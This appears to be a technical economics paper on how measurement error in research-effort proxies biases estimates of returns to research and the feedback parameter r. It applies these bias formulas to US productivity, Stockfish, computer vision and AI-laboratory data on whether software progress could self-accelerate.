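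Erdil and colleagues put the growth of research inputs between 1948 and 2014 at 5.15% a year. A series that grew steadily at that rate for 66 years would have a standard deviation of nearly 1 in logs. A reliability of 0.99 then allows a typical error of about 10% in each year's figure, and a reliability of 0.95 allows a little over 20%. Increasing the error in the number of researchers from 10% to 20% is therefore enough to make a usable estimate of λ worthless. Errors of either size seem quite possible in a series that relies on a rough estimate of researchers' wages.

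If the error is classical, reliability can't be lower than ρ², because κ would be negative. Random noise can't be correlated with productivity, so a correlation of 0.974 means that at least 95% of the proxy's variance comes from true effort. But this minimum isn't reassuring, because κ is zero there.

The formula also assumes that the analyst knows log A exactly. Errors in A cause an additional problem because the growth rate on the left side of the regression comes from the same series. If the analyst overestimates A at the start of a period, log A is too high and measured growth over the period is too low. This creates a negative correlation between the two even if they are unrelated, and can exaggerate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

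### Levels, trends and differences

A proxy that is 95% accurate can still produce the results in the table's last column, because it may be informative mainly about the trend. Nearly all the variance of a fast-growing series comes from its growth, and even a crude count will show that a field has become ten times larger. But the regression depends on whether effort was above or below its trend in a particular year, and a crude count may be nearly useless for measuring that.

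Suppose effort in a field grows by 0.85 log points a year, about the rate for staff at the leading AI laboratories. True effort fluctuates around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10%, and the proxy has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over ten annual figures, the trend has a variance of about 5.96. True fluctuations add 0.01 and errors add 0.04, so the reliability of the series in levels is 5.97/6.01, or 0.99. Removing the trend leaves only the fluctuations and errors, which lowers the reliability to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

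If software efficiency also grows steadily, including log A in the regression has nearly the same effect as removing the trend. The partial reliability is then about 0.2, so a true λ of 1 would be estimated at about 0.2. An analyst who plotted the proxy and true effort together would still see two almost identical lines and might reasonably conclude that measurement error was negligible.

Another common way to remove a trend is to study changes from one year to the next, known as first differences. Griliches and Hausman studied this method in panel data, which follow many people or firms over several years. They wanted to explain why coefficients often came out too small and statistically insignificant when economists removed fixed differences between firms to get a cleaner estimate. They showed that when the true variable changes slowly, differencing removes much of its variation but doesn't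 cancel independent errors. The change includes the errors from both years, so the variance of the error doubles.

For a single explanatory variable, their formula for the reliability of first differences is

var(x)(1 − p) / [var(x)(1 − p) + var(u)(1 − q)]

where p is the correlation of true effort with its own value a year earlier and q is the same for the error. In the example, let p be 0.8 for the fluctuations around the trend, so that a year of unusually high effort tends to follow another. With independent errors (q = 0), the reliability of annual changes is only about 0.05. Changes over five years are better, at 0.14, because effort has had more time to move while the errors are no larger. This is why Griliches and Hausman find that, when errors are independent, the longest available difference has the smallest bias.

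Lasting errors reverse the result. Griliches and Hausman give the example of a capital stock that counts machines for twenty years after their purchase, so an error in one year's investment stays in the total for that long and q is about 0.95. If the errors in the research example were that persistent, the reliability of annual changes would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and an error that never changed would cancel out of the annual changes completely.

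Whether to difference a proxy for research effort therefore depends on how long its errors last. Headcount at an AI laboratory probably has persistent errors, because the share of employees who do research shifts slowly. Annual changes in headcount may therefore be more trustworthy than the levels. The number of tests that Stockfish's developers run each month probably has short-lived errors, which differencing would make worse. Griliches and Hausman were less willing to assume persistence in errors than in the true variables, so differencing is a risky default for a proxy whose errors nobody has studied.

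### Research and productivity in the United States

American productivity data show how hard it is to recognise attenuation in a real estimate. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, and estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. A likelihood ratio test comparing the model's fit with and without an effect of research gave a p-value of 0.13, so if research had no effect, chance alone would produce an improvement in fit at least this large about 13% of the time. When they refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, λ was negative in six.

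American productivity fell in some years, so they could not use the logarithmic regression. They used maximum likelihood instead, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The formula for κ comes from least squares, so it is only a guide here.

The close correlation between the series is enough to explain the result. It makes the standard error so large that the test would probably miss a real effect, though it doesn't bias the estimate of λ. If λ were really 1 and the researcher count had no measurement error, an estimate with a standard error of 0.82 would differ significantly from zero at the 5% level only about 23% of the time. This rough calculation treats the estimates as normally distributed.

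Random error would make a significant result even less likely. With a reliability of 0.99, the estimates would centre on 0.81 instead of 1, and about one test in six would be significant. With a reliability of 0.95, they would centre on 0.03, and barely more than 5% of tests would be significant.

The estimated λ of 1.33 isn't small, though, which is some evidence against extreme attenuation. Dividing it by a κ of 0.81 gives a corrected λ of 1.65, which is high but possible. Dividing it by the κ of 0.03 gives about 52, which is too high to believe. Either the researcher count is more accurate than a κ of 0.03 implies, or the estimate is largely due to chance. Chance is plausible, since 1.33 is only 1.6 standard errors above zero.

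Erdil and colleagues put more weight on the possibility that the researcher count is the wrong measure. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of input affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have independent reasons. They think this strengthens a 2021 objection by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who argued that whether ideas appear to be getting harder to find depends on the choice of input measure.

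In these data, it is hard to distinguish a noisy measure of research effort from a measure of something else. Many American economic series grew steadily after 1948, and a series that shared only this growth with true research effort would still correlate closely with it. Its κ would be zero, because the two would have nothing in common once the regression removed the trend. Erdil and colleagues are right that these data don't support a large λ, but the data are also only weak evidence against one, because a test with so little power would usually fail to detect an effect even if λ were large.

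Classical error makes real effects harder to detect, but it doesn't create false ones. If λ is zero, κλ is zero however noisy the proxy is. The significant result for Stockfish (p = 0.004) therefore can't come from random errors in the test counts. It could come from errors that are correlated with progress, or from developers running more tests when the engine is improving quickly.

Noise in measured effort reduces statistical power. When effort explains only a small part of the variation in progress, noise multiplies the ratio of the estimate to its standard error by about √κ, so an analyst needs about 1/κ times as many observations to detect the same effect. That is about a quarter more data when κ is 0.81, and five times as much when κ is 0.2.

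### Comparing research teams in the same year

Comparing research projects from the same period, which therefore started from the same level of technology, avoids the shared trend. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) did this for 136 computer vision models, using a separate constant for each year. They related each model's improvement on the standard results of its day to the computing power its developers used and the research team's skill. They estimated skill with a neural network trained to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from the authors' track records.

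A 1% increase in compute was associated with a 0.15% to 0.18% faster rate of progress, and a 1% increase in the skill measure with a 0.28% to 0.30% faster rate. Besiroglu and colleagues expect the compute figure to be too low because of attenuation. They counted only the compute for each model's final training run, and the share of total compute used by earlier trial runs varies between projects. The compute estimates also rely on approximations.

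They add that the models' compute spans more than four orders of magnitude, so small errors should matter little. A rough calculation supports this. If the logarithm of compute were spread evenly over four orders of magnitude and the typical error were a factor of two, the reliability would be 0.94. The yearly constants remove the part of this spread that comes from growth over time. If only a quarter of the variance remained, the partial reliability would be 0.79, and correcting for the error would raise an estimate of 0.15 to about 0.18, which is still small.

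The selection of papers may also bias the estimate in the other direction. The dataset could include only papers that reported enough about their compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that the projects in these papers used compute more effectively than most.

Comparisons between teams don't give λ for a whole field. A team with twice the resources may get its result by reaching an idea before a rival does, and if every team doubled its resources, they would duplicate some of the extra work. Errors in the skill measure also complicate the estimate, because compute and skill tend to be high in the same projects.

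### Estimates from many studies

If attenuation is common, published estimates of λ should be low on average and higher where researchers measured effort better or corrected for error. The evidence fits this fairly well. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many studies of how the output of new ideas responds to research resources and found an average elasticity of about 0.2. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that doubling those resources raises the rate of new ideas by only about 15%.

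AI forecasts use much higher values, such as the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' model. Attenuation alone would reduce 1.40 to 0.2 only if κ were about 0.14. A noisy series with a strong trend can have a κ that low, as the laboratory example shows, but it would be surprising as an average over many studies with different countries, measures and methods. A κ of about 0.5 would be enough to reduce the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish to 0.2.

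Sequeira and Neves also found that estimates tended to be higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a method that replaces the variation in the proxy with variation from another source. If that source is unrelated to the proxy's errors, the method removes attenuation. It can also remove the bias from researchers moving to promising fields. Correcting that bias should usually lower the estimate, so the higher estimates suggest that random error was the larger problem in many of these studies.

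Other patterns also suggest that random error lowers the estimates. Estimates were lower when studies used a country's population in place of its research resources, and higher when they used research labour. Population is a very poor proxy for research effort because countries of the same size can differ greatly in how much research they do. Estimates were also lower in studies restricted to rich countries. Rich countries differ less in how much research they do, so the same errors make up a larger share of the measured variation. The true returns to extra research may also be lower in rich countries.

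This evidence is weaker than a direct test. The studies that used instrumental variables also differed from the others in their data and the countries they covered. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias as well. Instrumental variables usually give less precise estimates, so an estimate has to be larger to reach statistical significance. If significant results are easier to publish, the published estimates from this method will be higher on average even where the original proxy contained no error.

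## How input error changes the feedback parameter

Random error in measured effort shrinks the estimate of λ and also changes the estimate of β. Because r is λ divided by β, the error can leave the estimate of r unchanged, make it too low or make it too high, depending on whether progress has been steady, slowing or accelerating.

### How noise in effort biases β

Effort and software efficiency usually rise together, so when the proxy for effort is noisy, least squares in effect uses log A as a second, rougher measure of effort. The coefficient on log A then combines the effect of difficulty, which slows progress, with part of the effect of effort, which speeds it up. The two partly cancel, so the estimate of β is too low.

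The same problem arises in studies of schooling and wages. *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left* (Pei, Pischke and Schwandt, 2019) analyses regressions meant to separate the effect of schooling from that of a related variable such as ability. If the measure of ability is noisy, controlling for it removes only part of ability's effect, and the coefficient on schooling absorbs the rest. In the Jones law, effort corresponds to ability and log A to schooling.

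To find the size of the bias, write a for log A and x for the log of true effort, and suppose that effort follows the level of software along a straight line, with fluctuations v that are unrelated to a. Leaving out constants,

x = (g_I/g_A) a + v

The slope is g_I/g_A because x rises by g_I and a by g_A each year. The proxy is w = x + u, where u is classical error. The partial reliability κ from the previous section is then var(v) / (var(v) + var(u)).

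An analyst who knows a and w can make a best guess at x. The level of software alone suggests an effort of (g_I/g_A)a. The proxy will usually differ from this, and on average a share κ of the difference is real, so the best guess lies a share κ of the way toward the proxy:

best guess of x = κw + (1 − κ)(g_I/g_A) a

Putting this into the Jones law, y = c − βa + λx + e, gives the equation that least squares recovers in a large sample:

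y = c − [β − λ(1 − κ)(g_I/g_A)] a + κλw + error

The two estimates are therefore

estimated λ = κλ

estimated β = β − λ(1 − κ)(g_I/g_A)

Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, calls the second effect weight shifting and uses it to explain a puzzle about corporate investment. Studies repeatedly find that cash flow affects a firm's investment even when the regression includes q, the firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its capital. A widely used theory implies that it shouldn't. Abel's explanation is that q contains measurement error and is correlated with cash flow, so cash flow picks up part of the effect of q. The equivalent in research data would be a field where ideas don't get harder to find. The true β would be zero but the estimated β would be negative, so the analyst would conclude that each discovery makes the next one easier.

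Dividing the estimated β by the estimated λ gives the reciprocal of the regression estimate of r. Solving for the true r gives

1/r = κ × (1/regression estimate) + (1 − κ) × (1/growth ratio)

The true r therefore lies between the regression estimate and the growth ratio. It is close to the regression estimate if the proxy is good, and close to the growth ratio if the proxy's fluctuations are mostly noise.

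The formula assumes that A contains no error, effort is unrelated to other causes of progress, and the proxy has no drift error, which would distort the growth ratio. It also assumes that g_I/g_A is the slope of effort on log A, which is only approximately true when growth is uneven. An analyst with both series can estimate that slope directly by regressing the proxy on log A. Noise in the proxy does not bias this regression because the proxy is now the outcome. Pei and colleagues' title refers to this result.

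### Steady, slowing and accelerating progress

The direction of the bias in r depends on the trend in the rate of progress. Under the Jones law, the growth rate of A changes at the rate λg_I − βg_A. Substituting the biased estimates of λ and β gives the same number, because the terms that contain κ cancel. The regression therefore correctly estimates whether progress sped up or slowed down over the whole period, despite random errors in the effort figures. But its estimate of λ is too small, so its estimate of β must also be wrong to match the trend.

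The table shows an invented example in which λ, β and r are all 1 and κ is 0.5.

| Progress | g_I/g_A | Growth ratio | Estimated λ | Estimated β | Regression estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slowing | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Accelerating | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

When progress is steady, r g_I equals g_A, so the estimates of λ and β shrink by the same factor and their ratio is still correct.

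When progress is slowing, r g_I is below g_A, so the estimated β shrinks proportionally less than the estimated λ, and the regression understates r. When progress is accelerating, r g_I is above g_A, so the estimated β shrinks proportionally more, and the regression overstates r, with no upper limit. If effort in this example grew twice as fast as software, the estimated β would be zero and the estimated r would be infinite.

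The growth ratio errs in the opposite direction from the regression estimate, so an analyst can compare the two to check which way noise has biased the regression. If the growth ratio is higher, progress has been slowing and noise has made the regression estimate too low. If the growth ratio is lower, noise has made the regression estimate too high.

American productivity is close to the steady case. Erdil and colleagues estimated β at 5.42 for 1948 to 2014. With their λ of 1.33, that gives an r of 0.245. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, so the growth ratio is 0.27. Random error in the number of researchers could make λ almost meaningless, as the previous section showed, but it hardly affects r. Even with a κ of 0.03, the corrected r is only 0.27. Random error therefore doesn't explain the low estimate of r, though a measure of research that grows too fast or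 counts the wrong people could.

Progress in AI software may be accelerating. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume a constant rate of improvement, but they call the evidence for this quite weak and suggest that reasoning models may have sped progress up. Their growth ratio for the leading laboratories is 0.96. If β is 1 and the rate of progress has been rising by 10% a year, the true r is about 1.04, and a regression using a proxy with a κ of 0.5 would give about 1.15. The growth ratio could therefore fall below the true value while the regression estimate falls above it. This example is only an illustration, since nobody has a long enough series for language models to run such a regression.

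### The Stockfish estimate

Stockfish has the best data for trying out the formula. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of the engine's strength, about one every two weeks for a decade, and daily test counts from Fishtest.

Chess players and engines have Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. Erdil and colleagues converted these ratings into software efficiency using a rule from the Stockfish project that doubling an engine's speed adds 99 Elo points. They therefore counted a 99-point gain as a doubling of A.

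Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.392, β at 0.476 and r at 0.825, with standard errors of 0.079, 0.066 and 0.15. To test whether effort helps explain progress, they fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations and used it to predict the rest. Its log-likelihood on the later data was 2.79 units higher than that of a model in which effort has no effect, so it made those data about 16 times more probable. They describe this as only a slight advantage.

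Epoch AI, where the three authors worked, gives this estimate more weight than those for computer vision or reinforcement learning. It treats the result as weak evidence against a self-accelerating loop, if AI research resembles research on chess engines. The estimate is a little more than one standard error below 1, so a moderate bias would be enough to change that interpretation.

Stockfish is in the slowing case because its growth ratio, 0.55/0.23 or about 2.4, is far above the regression-type estimate of 0.825. The fitted parameters imply that its rate of progress fell by about 16% a year on average. If the test counts contain classical error, the 0.825 estimate is too low.

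With a κ of 0.73, for example, the formula gives

1/r = 0.73 × (1/0.825) + 0.27 × (0.23/0.55) = 0.885 + 0.113 = 0.998

so r is almost exactly 1. The table applies the same correction for other values of κ. It is an illustration and not a published result.

| κ | Corrected λ | Corrected β | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
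| 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 1.62 |

Both parameters rise as κ falls, but λ rises faster. When κ is 0.5, λ has doubled and β has risen by about a third.

All the rows imply the same slowdown in Stockfish's progress, so we can't use the slowdown to tell which row is right. But it leaves only one unknown, because every row satisfies β = 0.31 + 0.42λ. On this line, r is above 1 exactly when λ is above 0.54, so whether research on Stockfish had an r above 1 depends on how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. The average elasticity of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found across many studies would put r at about 0.5. If doubling the effort on Stockfish doubled the rate of progress, r would be about 1.4.

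If effort typically departs by 30% from the line that relates it to the level of software, random errors of only about 18% in the test counts would bring κ down to 0.73. Errors of that size seem plausible, given how much the tests vary in ambition. But the errors could be smaller, because Fishtest records its tests automatically and the model adds up effort over each interval, which averages out errors that last only a day or two. Nobody has measured κ for these data, so a value of 0.9 is as defensible as one of 0.7.

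The least-squares formula is also only a guide to how error would affect this estimate, because Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood. They modeled random shocks with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large shocks are much more common than under a normal distribution. They chose this distribution because of jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. A heavy-tailed model gives such a jump less influence on λ and β than least squares would.

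In the published model, extra effort makes progress more variable as well as faster. The estimate of λ therefore depends partly on how widely progress varies when many tests are running, and errors in the test counts would affect this evidence differently from the evidence on average speed. The bias is probably in the same direction as in the table, since random error weakens any relationship between the test counts and progress, but its size could be quite different. One could measure it by simulating data with a known r, adding errors to the effort series and fitting the model.

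### The case for the published estimate

Erdil and colleagues instead regard the gap between 0.825 and 2.4 as a good example of how the growth ratio can mislead when its conditions don't hold. The ratio needs steady growth or a large λ, and Stockfish seems to have neither, with an estimated λ of 0.39 and a slowdown of 16% a year.

They are right that 2.4 is a poor estimate of r. If r were 2.4, the growth in testing would have been enough to keep progress steady. An analyst who accepts this might object to a correction that averages a good estimate with a bad one.

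The correction uses the growth ratio only to measure how closely effort followed the level of software, which determines how much of effort's effect is attributed to log A. The correction would need this measure even if the growth ratio were useless as an estimate of r. Its exact value matters little when κ is high. At a κ of 0.73, changing the slope of effort on log A from 0.42 to 0.3 raises the corrected r from 1.00 to 1.04, and changing it to 0.6 lowers r to 0.96.

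The disagreement is therefore about κ. If the test counts measure effort almost perfectly, 0.825 is the better estimate and the growth ratio is wrong. If they don't, the gap between the two estimates comes from both a real slowdown and measurement error, and the gap alone isn't enough to determine how much is due to each.

Maximum likelihood doesn't solve this problem either. Erdil and colleagues recommend it when data are plentiful, but warn that its estimates may not converge on the true values if the model misspecifies the random shocks. Their model includes randomness in progress but not in measured effort. They also report that two quite similar ways of modelling the shocks give substantially different values of λ, β and r.

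### Effort that responds to progress

A more serious objection to both the published estimate and the correction is that effort may depend on how promising the research looks, which would make it endogenous. Erdil and colleagues did not adjust for this and acknowledge that it could overturn their finding that effort matters. They say it could make the estimated effect of effort too high or too low, depending on people's preferences.

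If developers run more tests when they can see easy gains ahead, the estimate of λ will be too high, because the regression will attribute all of the fast progress in busy periods to effort when part of it came from the gains being easy. The estimate will be too low if developers work hardest when the engine has stopped improving, since busy periods will then tend to be the ones when progress is difficult.

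If this response adds φ to λ, it also adds φ(g_I/g_A) to β, because the regression still has to match the trend in progress. A positive φ therefore moves r toward the growth ratio, while noise in effort moves it away.

The two biases could cancel out. Suppose κ is 0.73 and φ is 0.145, meaning that periods with 10% more effort would have had 1.45% faster progress even without the extra effort. Noise would then lower the estimate of λ by exactly as much as the developers' response raises it. The published values of λ, β and r would all be correct, and correcting only for noise would wrongly raise r from 0.83 to 1.00.

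For an open-source project like Stockfish, a positive φ seems more likely than a negative one, because contributors choose what to work on and tend to join promising projects. A new method, such as the neural network of 2020, also creates many follow-up ideas to test. If φ is positive, the corrected values of r in the table are too high. But φ could also be negative, and the data don't show how strong the response is in either direction.

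The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, but Erdil and colleagues found none for Stockfish that was both plausible and well recorded.

### Errors in measured efficiency

Random errors in A can also raise the estimate of β, because the growth rate on the left side of the regression comes from the same series as log A on the right.

Economists who study economic growth have the same problem. They regress countries' growth on initial income to estimate the speed of convergence, which is how quickly poor countries catch up with rich ones, and errors in initial income can make convergence look too fast. Hauk and Wacziarg (2009), in *A Monte Carlo study of growth regressions*, tested several methods on simulated data with known parameters. Methods that compared each country only with itself over time greatly overstated the speed of convergence, while a method that compared countries' averages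 over the whole period understated it. Estimates for Stockfish resemble the methods that overstated it, because they rely entirely on changes over time within one project.

The size of the bias depends on the length of the periods. When the errors are small and independent, the estimated β is approximately a weighted average of the true β and the reciprocal of the progress made in one period. The weight on the reciprocal rises with the variance of the errors. Suppose that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, the true β is 1, and errors make up 6% of the variation in log A that remains after accounting for effort. With annual data, the reciprocal is 1.09 and the estimate is almost exactly right. With quarterly data, the reciprocal is 4.3 and the estimate is 1.2. The regression needs short periods for other reasons, but they make this bias worse.

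An overestimate of β doesn't necessarily mean an underestimate of r. If effort and software have grown together, the estimate of λ rises too, again because the regression has to fit the trend in progress. This moves the estimate of r toward the growth ratio, so for Stockfish the estimate would be too high.

But the effect on Stockfish is probably small, because its efficiency rose so much over the decade that modest errors in its ratings hardly matter. In a rough calculation with random errors of 2 Elo points and a correlation of 0.5 between log A and log effort, β rises by about 0.005 and r by less than 0.02.

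An error in the conversion from Elo points to efficiency would matter much more. If a doubling of speed corresponded to 80 Elo points instead of 99, every change in log A would be 24% larger. The estimate of λ would stay the same, β would fall, and both the growth ratio and the regression estimate of r would rise by 24%. The published estimate of r would rise from 0.825 to 1.02, even without any correction for noise in effort.

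AI has no equally simple conversion, because some improvements save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, which improves performance far more at high training compute than at low. They warn that compute and software have grown together, so gains that analysts attribute to software may have come from rising compute or depended on it. If so, the historical growth of A overstates how fast software would improve on a fixed stock of compute. An r estimated from that growth would be too high for a scenario in which only software improves, even if the analyst measured effort accurately.

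## When research labour and compute are measured with different accuracy

A laboratory does research with people and with compute for experiments. Combining the two into one measure of effort hides the fact that, in the feedback loop, better software supplies more automated researchers but not more chips. If only software improves, progress depends on how much extra labour can achieve with a fixed stock of compute.

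### Labour's share of research effort

The simplest way to combine the inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard model of production from labour and capital:

I = K^(ε_K) L^(1−ε_K)

L is research labour, and K here is the compute used for experiments. The compute elasticity ε_K is the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by one percent. If AI does all the labour and K is fixed, L is proportional to A, so effort is proportional only to A^(1−ε_K). Putting this into the Jones law makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ(1−ε_K)−β), and progress accelerates only if

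(1 − ε_K) r > 1

Ho and Whitfill put ε_K at about two thirds, which divides r by three. Their central estimates from paper counts, which Chan and colleagues give as 1.2 to 1.9, fall to 0.4 to 0.63, and their laboratory estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32. All the adjusted estimates are below 1. An accelerating loop would need an r above 3 before this division, and only the highest of their 90% intervals reaches that.

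This conclusion is very sensitive to ε_K. An r of 1.9 is large enough if ε_K is below 0.47, but an r of 1.2 is large enough only if ε_K is below 0.17. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute's share is 59% to 75% is based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The lower figure is based on $1 billion of research compute and about $700 million of salaries. The higher one includes equity and counts only research staff.

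Spending shares equal elasticities only if laboratories balance their inputs as the theory assumes. Laboratories may buy compute ahead of need, or hire slowly because they can't train newcomers faster. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. Those guesses imply an ε_K of about 0.29, which would lower an r of 1.9 to 1.35. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

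The adjustment may also be too harsh because better software can make experiments cheaper. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, both inputs double and the condition is again r > 1. This doesn't apply if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

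### How error in compute changes the labour coefficient

With good enough data, an analyst could estimate the two elasticities directly and not rely on spending shares. Substituting Cobb-Douglas effort into the logarithmic regression gives

y = c − βa + λ_L l + λ_K k + e

where l and k are the logarithms of labour and compute, λ_L = λ(1 − ε_K) and λ_K = λε_K. The feedback with compute held fixed is λ_L/β, so the labour coefficient is the important one.

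Suppose that the labour figures are exact, the compute figures contain classical error, and the analyst already knows β. Laboratories tend to add staff and compute together. Let b be the average percentage rise in compute that goes with a one percent rise in labour, and let κ be the partial reliability of the compute figures once labour is accounted for. The bias then has the same form as the one in β, with labour in the place of log A:

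estimated λ_K = κλ_K

estimated λ_L = λ_L + λ_K(1 − κ)b

Error in measuring compute shifts some of its estimated effect to labour. For example, suppose the true λ_L is 0.2, the true λ_K is 0.4, κ is 0.5 and b is 1.5, which is close to the ratio of compute growth to staff growth in Ho and Whitfill's laboratory figures. The estimates are then 0.5 for labour and 0.2 for compute, so labour's effect appears to be two and a half times as large as compute's when its true effect is half as large. If β is 0.4, the true feedback is 0.5 and progress fades, but the estimated feedback is 1.25, which implies that progress accelerates.

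If the compute figures were pure noise, the labour coefficient would rise to 0.8, the value the analyst would get by leaving compute out. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows the same effect in a regression of heart disease on stress and coffee, where adding noise to the stress measure moves the coffee coefficient toward its value in a regression on coffee alone. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that this effect disappears only if the two inputs are uncorrelated. That is unlikely for laboratories that are growing quickly.

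The table extends the invented example to errors in labour. It assumes that the variance of compute around its usual relation to labour is half the variance of labour. Each noisy series has enough error that its partial reliability would be 0.5 if the other series were measured exactly.

| Series with errors | Estimated λ_L | Estimated λ_K | Estimated feedback with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
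| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Compute only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Labour only | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Both, errors unrelated | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Both, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Noise in headcount biases estimates of the software-only feedback downward. *Variance as a predictor of health outcomes* (2022) points out that when headcount and compute are both noisy, the direction of the bias depends partly on how their errors are correlated. For instance, an analyst who misjudges how much of a large company belongs to its AI laboratory will get both staff and compute wrong in the same direction. Compute is probably the noisier series for AI laboratories, since outsiders usually have to infer it from published models or chip purchases, so estimates are more likely to overstate the feedback than to understate it.

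The closest precedent comes from manufacturing. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2016), in *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error*, argue that firms' capital records are especially poor because errors in depreciation build up over time. Even in American census data, two standard measures of the same capital differ by 15% to 20%. They conclude that, when there are no unobserved differences in productivity, noise in capital makes the labour coefficient too high, as in the formula above.

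Their simulations show that this result doesn't always hold. The simulated firms' productivity changes over time and affects hiring and investment, and the true coefficients are 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour. With errors of about 30% in capital, a standard method that corrects for productivity but not for measurement error gave 0.32 and 0.52, both too low. Correcting for one problem can therefore change how the other affects the estimates. In real data from China, India and Chile, correcting for both typically doubled the capital coefficient.

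### Whether labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that ε_K stays constant however scarce compute becomes relative to labour. A more general model replaces this assumption with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. When researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so abundant labour can eventually make up for fixed compute, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort however many automated researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

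Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate for AI research. Epoch AI had turned to other parts of the economy for guidance, including a study of manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, produced the first estimate from AI laboratories. They used yearly data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024, which gave them fewer than 30 observations. Their baseline regression is

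log(research compute / headcount) = constant + σ log(wage / compute price)

with a separate constant for each laboratory.

A second version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu measure this as the ratio of research compute to training compute, so the regression includes the logarithm of training compute on its right side.

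| Variable | How Whitfill and Wu measured it |
|---|---|
| Headcount | PitchBook's estimates of all staff, with no separate figure for researchers |
| Training compute | Sum over each laboratory's notable models, or the previous year's figure if it released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Wage | Staff spending divided by headcount where financial statements exist, and otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources |
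| Compute price | Cloud rental price per unit of computation, with guesses about which chips each laboratory used |

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The version with near-frontier experiments gives the opposite result, with an estimate of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

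Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the baseline estimate is less stable than this description suggests. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers the estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, slightly below 1, where labour and compute are complements. The estimate from the second version stays close to zero or below in every check.

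### Errors that make the inputs look like complements

In both versions, the price ratio is an explanatory variable, so random errors in wages or compute prices shrink the estimate of σ toward zero and make labour and compute look more complementary than they are. In the baseline, errors in research compute affect only the outcome, so they add scatter but no bias if they are random. Random error therefore can't explain an estimate of 2.58 if the true σ is below 1.

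Headcount errors are more complicated. For about half the observations, Whitfill and Wu calculated wages by dividing staff spending by headcount. If they overstate headcount by 10%, both the compute-to-labour ratio and the wage come out too low by the same proportion. The error moves both sides of the regression together and creates a false slope of 1. For these observations, the estimate tends to

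Rσ + (1 − R)

where R is the reliability of the price ratio. Headcount errors thus move the estimate toward 1 without taking it past 1.

Compute prices may also contain a systematic error. If better software made experiments cheaper, their true cost fell faster than the rental price of chips. Suppose software efficiency rose by 3% for every 1% rise in the measured ratio of wages to compute prices. A true σ of 1.40 would then produce the baseline estimate of 2.58, so research labour and compute would still be substitutes, but much weaker ones than the estimate implies.

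The near-frontier version has a more serious problem, because its measure of research compute is just training compute divided by three. The number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate of σ really comes from how headcount varies with training compute and prices. Noise in training compute then passes into the coefficient on prices, in the same way that noise in compute passes into the coefficient on labour. If the model is correct and the one-third ratio is accurate, the estimate tends to

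σ × [1 − (1 − κ)s]

Here κ is the partial reliability of the training compute figures, and s is the percentage rise in training compute for each one percent rise in the price ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year, much faster than any likely growth in wages relative to compute prices, so s could easily be 4. The estimate would then be zero if κ were 0.75, whatever the true σ, and negative if κ were lower. Noise is therefore a simple explanation for the estimate of −0.10, which the economic model rules out, though this illustration doesn't prove that noise caused it.

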